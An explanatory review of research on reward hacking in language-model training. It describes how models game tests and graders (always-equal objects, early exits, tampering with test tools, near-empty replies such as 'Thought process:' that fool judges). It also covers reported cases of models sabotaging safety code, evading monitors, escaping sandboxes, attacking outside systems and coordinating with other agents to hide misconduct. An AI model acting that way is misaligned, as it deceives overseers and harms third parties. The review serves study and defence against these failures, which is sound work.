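Suppose a model writes programs that read dates, and the only date in the tests is 05/05/2026. Program A reads the first number as the day and program B reads it as the month, so both pass. In one possible world, users are happy with either program. In a second, they need the day first, so B is wrong but still passes. In a third, they need the month first, so A is wrong but still passes.

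Training runs identically in all three cases. It starts from the same model and, with the same random choices, samples the same programs, gets the same verdicts and makes the same updates. Training never uses information about what users need, so the records match at every step, however long it lasts.

A training run's record can't show whether the reward accepted any errors, because a run with accepted errors and a run without them can produce the same record. An alarm based on that record that goes off in the run with errors also goes off in the run without them. If the alarm involves chance, its detection rate in the first run equals its false-alarm rate in the second.

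The second limit is that knowing errors exist doesn't reveal which outputs are wrong. This knowledge rules out the first world but leaves the other two, which give opposite labels to A and B. A monitor that uses only the record must label each program the same way in both. For any accepted output, the monitor's chance of being wrong is therefore at least one half in one of the two worlds.

The third limit is that no correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce errors without reducing right answers in both the second and third worlds. A change to training that makes A rarer and B no rarer achieves this in the third world, but in the second it reduces right answers without reducing errors. If a correction could work in both, a developer might accept not knowing which outputs are wrong.

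The KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it restrains a move towards right answers just as much as a move towards errors. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of an accepted error can't differ from its starting value by more than √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points at a KL of 0.02.

### How far the limits reach

The growth condition rests on the assumptions that the verifier stays fixed, that it never rejects a right answer, and that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. Real training takes finite steps, using gradients estimated from samples. In the artificial problem, finite steps stayed close to the continuous path when the learning rate was small, but those steps still used exact gradients.

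The three limits hold up better. The swapping argument works step by step, so it covers ordinary training. It still holds if the verifier also rejects some right answers, because that only adds possible worlds. It fails if someone adds tests based on what users need, because the record then depends on the truth.

The limits rule out guarantees that hold whatever the truth turns out to be. Some monitors may still work on some tasks, since anyone who knows that the users live in London can tell which date program is right. But if the training record would be the same whatever the truth is, nobody can learn the truth from the record alone. This helps sort the warning signs that people use. Average reward, output length and KL divergence all come from the record alone. A sudden jump in both reward and KL divergence, as in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed run, is a warning only to someone who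 already knows how collapse looks on similar tasks. Held-out tests, human audits and monitors with separate information about the task add information from outside the record.

### Correcting training with audits

An audit, in Moya and colleagues' sense, reveals whether a particular accepted output is right. They use audits to change each update as follows:

1. Audit a random sample of the accepted outputs.
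2. Use the errors found to estimate the direction that makes accepted errors more common. If the sample is a quarter of the outputs, each error counts four times to stand in for those that nobody checked.
3. Remove the part of this direction that would change the acceptance rate.
4. Subtract what remains from the ordinary update.

The third step is needed because the same parameters produce right and wrong answers, so making errors less likely can also make right answers less likely. If the correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, each error it removes must be replaced by a right answer, since every accepted output is either right or wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that such a correction reduces errors and increases right answers at the current policy, provided that the audits cover the errors well enough and the correction outweighs the effect of the verifier's reward.

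The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the prompt, to produce a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. The model first learned from a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. GRPO then trained it for 20 rounds of 16 outputs each. The figures in the table are percentages of outputs on new problems, and every row after the first is an average over five runs.

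| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO alone | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| With correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| With correction, half audited | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

GRPO alone and GRPO with full audits ended within one percentage point of each other on the reward, but the unaudited model was almost always wrong and the audited model was almost always right. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs reduced the number of audits per run from 293 to about 72, with little loss of accuracy.

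The run recovered mostly because of the audit labels. The projection in step 3 mattered less than the theory might suggest. Without it, the model learned more slowly at first, but with full audits it ended at 98.4% correct.

The experiment was also an easy case for auditing. The researchers had taught the model to copy hints, so errors were common from the start, and a program could label every output perfectly. Rare errors are harder to find. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, 72 random audits miss all of them nearly half the time, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 300.

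Real audits also make mistakes. Zhang had to abandon an initial manual check of 24 programs that the original tests had accepted and the extra tests had rejected, because eight of the verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. A second check, of 20 programs judged to be wrong, also failed when evidence overturned six of the judgements. As successive versions of Zhang's rules got better at excusing harmless failures, the share of programs with conflicting test results that counted as truly wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. An audit correction based on the first set of labels would have discouraged many acceptable programs.

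### Held-out tests and altered tasks

Held-out tests are cheaper than human audits. The developer keeps some tests out of the reward and looks for outputs that pass the rewarded tests but fail the others. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared this method with two others on 154 hard programming problems. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let coding agents read and edit the rest. The other two methods were checking for edits to the test files and having language models judge the final programs. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

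The hidden tests wrongly flagged some legitimate programs that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. They also missed some shortcuts. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a program that passed every visible and hidden test without solving the general problem, because the tests covered too little. Hidden tests that come from the same source as the visible ones are likely to have the same gaps.

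Watching for edits had a different weakness, because it could flag correct solutions as hacks. Google's Gemini deleted the test script in six cases, but its solutions were all correct. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up files when it finished.

Ordinary mistakes can also contribute to a gap between two sets of tests, so the gap doesn't measure gaming alone. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Each exploit has its own flawed verifier, and a "secure" verifier scores the same programs. The group measures hacking as the gap between the two rewards. When it trained Qwen 3 models, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and programs with ordinary bugs rather than exploits accounted for much of the gap.

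EleutherAI also plans to test "canaries", which are easily exploited problems that developers add to an evaluation to catch gaming early. Nine problems in *EvilGenie* accidentally worked a little like canaries. Their tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers, so a genuine solution could easily fail. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded test answers on four of those nine problems and on only one of the other 145.

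Developers can also change a task in a way that shouldn't affect a genuine solution, then check whether the model's solution still works. Helff and colleagues' renaming check for train puzzles does this and also catches disguised shortcuts. In one puzzle, GPT-5 listed individual cars by name but phrased the list as a general rule, which a reader could easily mistake for a real answer. However, developers have to know which changes are harmless, and each change exposes only the shortcuts that depend on what was changed. Renaming the trains would not catch a wrong rule about red cars that happened to fit every train in the puzzle.

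### Reading the output and the reasoning

A person or a language model can also read what the policy writes. On *EvilGenie*'s clearly specified problems, GPT-5 caught every case of gaming or shortcut-taking that people had confirmed, with one false alarm. People confirmed only 12 cases across the benchmark, though, and they mostly reviewed programs that some method had already flagged, so the count would not include shortcuts that every method missed.

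Adding a second judge helps less than it seems to. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two language-model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 mostly difficult cases that people had labelled, each judge matched the human label in 19. The two judges agreed on 23 of these cases, and both were wrong in 5 of them.

False alarms can also outnumber real ones when gaming is rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its judges' thresholds to flag 5% of honest outputs. If 1% of outputs are hacks and such a judge catches them all, only about 17% of its alarms are real.

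Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes reveals a shortcut that isn't visible in the answer. But the reasoning can also look normal when the model is gaming the reward. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a verifier that accepted any negative number. One model worked through a counting problem in the usual way, reached 115,200 and answered −115,200. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning can make the reasoning even less informative, because the model may learn to hide a shortcut rather than stop using it.

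Wang and colleagues propose a test that works even if the model doesn't describe its shortcut. They cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately and record the average reward at each point. A model solving a hard problem should need most of its reasoning, while one copying a leaked answer can earn the reward almost at once. They treat an output as gaming if it earns rewards earlier than the starting model's outputs do on average.

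The early-answer test detected reward gaming better than a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. When mathematics prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, the early-answer test scored close to 1 and the 72-billion-parameter model about 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, the test scored about 0.6 and the model below 0.1. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence changed in much the same way whether or not the model being trained was gaming the reward, so neither was a useful sign.

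The early-answer test uses only the policy and the verifier, so Moya and colleagues' limits apply to it. It gets around them by assuming that gaming takes less reasoning than solving the problem. The test could therefore flag a model that had legitimately learned to solve hard problems in fewer steps, or miss a shortcut that took a lot of reasoning. It also needs some reasoning to cut short. In one setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to skip its reasoning altogether, so neither method had anything to examine.

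*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups outputs by the gradients they produce, and someone then has to inspect examples from each group to identify the one containing the hacks. The method detected gaming from the earliest saved versions of one model, but it became less accurate once more than 90% of outputs were hacks because it tends to split outputs into groups of similar size.

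The timing of the check also matters. Zhang's check before training worked well, but it was tested on models whose mistakes hardly changed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, finds that a verifier's errors usually shift as the policy improves, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy later. The survey recommends measuring the verifier on the policy's own outputs and searching for wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

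## Does gaming the reward in training make a model dangerous elsewhere?

Reward hacking often only lowers the quality of a model's output. Models trained against an instruction checker wrote worse answers, and models trained against a flawed answer checker made arithmetic errors. These failures stay within the task the reward covers, so a better reward can fix them. Hacking would be more serious if it also changed how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Models carry useful skills from one task to another, so a model that learns to fake test results might also cheat on other tasks.

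### Anthropic's coding study

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already studied in a controlled setting how simple gaming can develop into more concerning behaviour. In November 2025 it published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which used programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears across many tasks after a model is trained on something narrow.

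According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model which exploits existed because a policy can't learn an exploit that it never samples. In some runs they described the exploits in the prompt, and in others they taught the model about them before reinforcement learning began, using synthetic documents such as invented news articles and blog posts.

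The model then trained on programming tasks with three known ways to cheat the tests. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. It could also stop with a success signal before the tests ran, or alter the testing tool to report a pass.

Once the model had learned to use these exploits, it also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. These covered how it answered questions about its goals and values, whether it would disrupt a system that monitors it, and whether it would frame a colleague. Press accounts say it sabotaged code for AI safety research in 12% of trials. The training rewarded only passing the programming tests, so it never directly rewarded sabotage.

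### The same experiment on open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the study on Anthropic's model, because its weights and training tasks are not public. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with four open models. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. They trained the models on competitive programming problems with the same three holes and, as a control, ran the same training with the holes closed.

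When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them under most settings, even though the prompt also told them not to. When the models knew about the exploits only from documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misconduct was much less consistent. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model classed as misaligned in the four document-based runs that learned to hack and in two of the worst prompt-based runs.

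| Model | Learned of exploits from | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2 | 3 | 7 | 27 |
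| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3 | 1 | 18 | 4 |

Most of the misconduct appeared in the two tests that gave the models a task to carry out. Their answers to questions stayed mostly harmless, so a developer who only talked to them would have noticed little. The two runs of Olmo 7B, which differed only in random seed, produced models that framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials.

Some of this misconduct may not come from hacking. The 7-billion-parameter control model, which had no loopholes to exploit, also drifted slightly towards misconduct, which makes the increase in the hacking runs less certain. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents raised the overall misconduct score before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect in Anthropic's model. In another set of runs, which combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack but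 its misconduct score fell.

Golechha and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the weaker result. Three exploits are easy to memorise, so a model can learn them as isolated tricks without becoming more inclined to cheat. A greater variety of exploits might teach it a general habit of looking for ways to earn the reward. Open models may also associate reward hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. For comparison, they fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, an older way of producing emergent misalignment, which raised its score by only about four points.

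They also found that a KL penalty affected what the models wrote in their reasoning. Models trained without the penalty tended to mention the exploit before using it, while those trained with it more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then submitted the exploit. The runs without the penalty showed more misconduct elsewhere. This rests on a few runs, but a penalty meant to limit damage from a flawed reward could make the hacking harder to spot.

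### Permission in the prompt

MacDiarmid and colleagues also changed how the training prompt described hacking. Models trained under a strict prohibition were more likely to sabotage and lie, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When the prompt described the hacks as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting, the model still learned them but misbehaved less elsewhere.

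The usual explanation is that the prompt changes what the hack implies about the model. Golechha and colleagues think emergent misalignment happens when a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Rewarding a hack that the prompt forbids also rewards disobedience. When the prompt permits the hack, the model can earn the same reward without breaking an instruction, so it has less bad conduct to generalise from.

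Giving a model permission to hack doesn't fix the reward, so the model still submits programs that don't work, and it learns to hack sooner. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six instructions, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack under all six, and it learned fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking.

Their results did not clearly confirm that permission limits the spread. They report the most misconduct on the monitoring and colleague tests with inoculation prompts, apparently the reverse of what Anthropic found. The comparison is a weak test because it used one small model and a KL penalty that seems to reduce wider misconduct anyway. For now, the evidence that permission works comes mainly from Anthropic's models.

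### Pursuing the reward itself

Anthropic's next experiment used far more hackable tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments, all of which they knew to be hackable. An environment is a collection of tasks together with the system that runs and scores them. The researchers consider this setup a plausible picture of a real training run at a company that had not worked hard to prevent and detect hacking.

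The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, did more than exploit coding tests. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its isolated workspace and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

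However, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that lacked either a clear grader or a harmful way to earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond its current task. Its written reasoning during the harmful actions was about satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

This pattern differs from the one in the November 2025 study. A generally malicious model should misbehave whether or not anyone is scoring it, and sabotaging safety research fits that description. Hacker-Opus looks more like a reward-seeker, a term OpenAI uses on its alignment blog for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in deployment.

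A reward-seeker might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its values. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first motive more likely in current cases. A model with that motive is less alarming than one with a hidden plan, but its good behaviour may not carry over to situations where it sees no grader. It can also do a great deal of harm if it believes that a score depends on doing so.

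Ordinary safety tests may miss a reward-seeker. Qi and colleagues report that problems with Hacker-Opus are very hard to detect with standard alignment evaluations. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one of their hacking models it was in an evaluation reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did, although the differences and samples were small.

The model that Qi and colleagues started from never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations, so the training changed its behaviour. But this comparison can't show whether the change came from hacking or from long reinforcement learning in general. A better control would be a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, similar to the control Golechha and colleagues used.

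### How easily models learn to hack

This spread can only happen if a model first learns to hack, and some models learn slowly. EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning in Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts the model could make. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

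EleutherAI then temporarily set aside reinforcement learning, fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, and tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%.

The two models were therefore about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use them. EleutherAI suggests that this difference may also explain why Qwen learned to hack so slowly. The experiment measured only whether hacking spreads to other hacks, not whether it leads to lying or sabotage.

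A model family's tendency to hack also depends on the training method. GPT-OSS generalised readily from EleutherAI's worked examples, but it was the family that did not learn to hack in Golechha and colleagues' document-based runs. Task difficulty also matters. Golechha and colleagues saw more consistent hacking after switching to problems so hard that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. This fits GRPO's formula, which reinforces an exploit most strongly when no honest program in its group passes.

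### Loopholes in laws and regulations

Laws and regulations resemble reward functions because they set measurable conditions that only partly express their purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether reinforcement learning would find the gaps between the conditions and the purpose. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before regulators closed a known loophole, 20 contain planted loopholes, and 20 move the planted loopholes into fictional worlds.

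In each round, the policy reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a strategy in plain language. A second language model translates the strategy into actions and works out the result. The system then turns each successful loophole into a new rule that forbids it, so the policy has to find another. A strategy that breaks a rule earns nothing. Any other strategy earns

reward = 0.5 or 1 + rank within its group

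It gets 1 if it beats the best result so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. Rank runs from 0 to 1, so the best new loophole in a group can earn 2.

On the historical rules, a trained 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that regulators later closed, though nobody had asked it to look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues also had the untrained model write the same number of strategies, and it found 53.75%. Most of the ability therefore existed before training, and some of it may come from texts about the real cases. Training also raised the share of strategies that matched a real loophole from 84% to 91%.

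On the planted loopholes, about a third of the trained model's distinct strategies matched none of the known answers. Liu and colleagues count these as new discoveries, but a strategy can also fail to match because it wouldn't work. Another language model judged the matches, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled historical cases.

SocioHack trained its policy on the rule systems themselves, so it doesn't show that a model trained to cheat on code will go on to exploit tax law. It does show that a developer who rewarded a model for results under real regulations might get legal but unwelcome strategies. The usual safeguards offer little protection against this. Language models often refuse openly harmful requests, but Liu and colleagues found that they rarely refuse a request that only asks for the highest score.

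### Cheating when the score is a measurement

Companies and outside organisations also score models to find out what they can do. A model that has learned to chase rewards in training may chase these scores too. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in METR's test tasks. In later tests based partly on those tasks, o3 was the most prone to such behaviour of the five models compared.

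By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

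METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
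|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underrate the model, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Other evidence, however, leads METR to doubt that GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of other leading models.

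METR believes that the test prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't isolate the effect of training. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the report before publication, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a developer that can detect crude cheating would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

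### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an evaluation, not a training run. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find weaknesses in software and had turned off safeguards that protect its public products. The evaluation used a scorer, which played the same role as a reward in training.

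Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 tasks made up about 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that the agents (copies of a model, each working on a task with software tools) discussed with one another.

The agents were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Nearly all of these agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

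Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They kept going because they had read a public description of the evaluation and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

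This failure is more elaborate than the boat race. Points that the boat actually received shaped its policy, whereas these agents acted on a mistaken belief about a scoring rule. Their behavior fits OpenAI's description of reward-seeking.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some refused to take part, but over 90% of the agents active on the shared message board at the height of the attack joined in. Messages from other agents helped persuade them. One agent stopped because it lacked permission, then continued when another told it to go ahead.

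Wijk and colleagues could not read all the evidence because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They acknowledge that the model made mistakes and that they could not rule out that it had deliberately deceived them.

OpenAI later tested how readily its models would compromise computer systems during such tasks. Adding the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. An evaluation with impossible tasks, few safeguards and days of computing time is therefore weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

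### Tracing the conduct back to training

The incident led OpenAI to pause some training and review how the research model had been trained. The review found that during one of the runs that produced the model, it tried to cheat more often by looking for hidden files or evaluation code, or by testing the limits of its tools, and that training then reinforced these attempts. OpenAI concludes that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

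The records show that the model learned to cheat in training and later cheated in the evaluation. They don't show whether it would have behaved well if cheating hadn't been rewarded, because OpenAI has no otherwise identical model trained without those rewards. OpenAI also identifies other contributing factors, including persistence on impossible tasks and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

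Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. METR had earlier called for investigations that would cover it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

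Qi and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this. In one of their simulations, which recreated the Hugging Face incident, Hacker-Opus attacked the simulated systems, while the model it was trained from did not. The experiment shows that training on many hackable tasks can produce this kind of behavior. It can't show that the same thing happened at OpenAI, which used a different model and different tasks. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking only "a plausible risk factor".

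Anthropic's own incidents are harder to explain this way. Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first thought the models had sincerely mistaken the real internet for a simulation, because they said so in their reasoning. After a closer investigation, it concluded that they had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and had pursued the task recklessly.

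Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause. Such reasoning occurred in reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. Adding alignment tasks to the training made it rarer. The search concentrated on biased reasoning, so it leaves open whether reward hacking made the models more reckless. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened.

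## Can learned reward models be made reliable enough for long training?

No program can check whether a counselling reply helped someone or whether a short story is good. For such tasks, developers train against a reward model or a language model that judges each answer. Policies learn to exploit both, so researchers have looked for ways to make that harder.

### What reward models get wrong

A reward model learns whatever separates the answers people preferred from the ones they rejected. People can't always check the answers they compare, so they may favour one that is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with what they already think. A reward model trained on their choices can't easily distinguish these preferences from real judgements of quality.

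The resulting bias depends on the task. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that policies wrote overlong summaries when the reward model scored general quality. When the reward model scored factual accuracy, summaries became too short, presumably because a short summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Policies trained to be helpful assistants overused formulaic layouts.

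Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which it picks the answer that people preferred. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models with similar accuracy can still choose very different outputs. They pretrained five copies of a language model, T5, that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons. On summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. They disagreed even more about the outputs of a policy trained against one of them.

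The held-out comparisons resemble the ones used in training, so accuracy on them measures how well a reward model scores typical answers. Optimisation produces unusual answers, and reward models that fit the comparisons equally well can score these answers very differently.

### Scoring with several reward models

If reward models disagree about the answers that one of them overrates, a developer can use several models and distrust answers with widely different scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They then tried three ways of combining the scores. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third uses

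mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

where λ determines how much disagreement counts against an answer.

Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because one model greatly overrates it, but the second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2. The second answer also ranks higher under the third rule with λ = 0.5, because the first answer's variance of 4 lowers its combined score to 1, while the second answer's score stays at 2.5.

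Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a larger reward model as the true reward. In some runs they also reversed 25% of the training labels, because human annotators often disagree. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, quality never fell under either cautious rule, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered quality.

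All five of Coste and colleagues' reward models started from the same pretrained network, so they probably shared many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when each member has its own pretraining run, although both kinds beat a single model. Training determines only the differences between scores, so one model might score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do and always supply the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by pushing the scores for each pair of answers towards a sum of zero during training.

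Even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not eliminate reward hacking. If all five models in an ensemble overrate a formulaic layout, the lowest score will be high and the variance small, so using the lowest score or penalizing variance still rewards the layout. Separate pretraining also can't remove a bias that comes from the human comparisons, since all the models learn from the same data.

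Ensembles also take a lot of compute and memory. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, including a single network with several scoring outputs and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) studies how to estimate uncertainty from one trained reward model. Ensemble members that share more of the network use less memory, but they are likely to make more of the same errors.

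### Judges that read the answer

A language model that reads an answer before judging it can still reward superficial features. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering this when one of their training runs collapsed. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer and returning yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept accepting it.

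Zhao and colleagues then gave ten near-empty responses to a range of judges. The table shows the percentage of questions in one multi-subject set on which each judge accepted two of these responses as correct.

| Judge | A single colon | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.2 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 28.9 |
| o1 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
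| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The larger Qwen judge was much easier to fool than the smaller one. Even o1, which did well here, accepted "Thought process:" on 10.8% of questions from another set. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, didn't reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Hiding the question from the judge helped considerably. A judge that sees the question may be solving it, finding that its own answer matches the reference, and accepting the response even though it contains no answer.

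### Written rubrics

With a rubric, the judge checks separate criteria instead of forming one overall impression, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable this reward is with a weak judge and a strong one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

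Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had started marking as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The stronger judge also allowed longer training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint.

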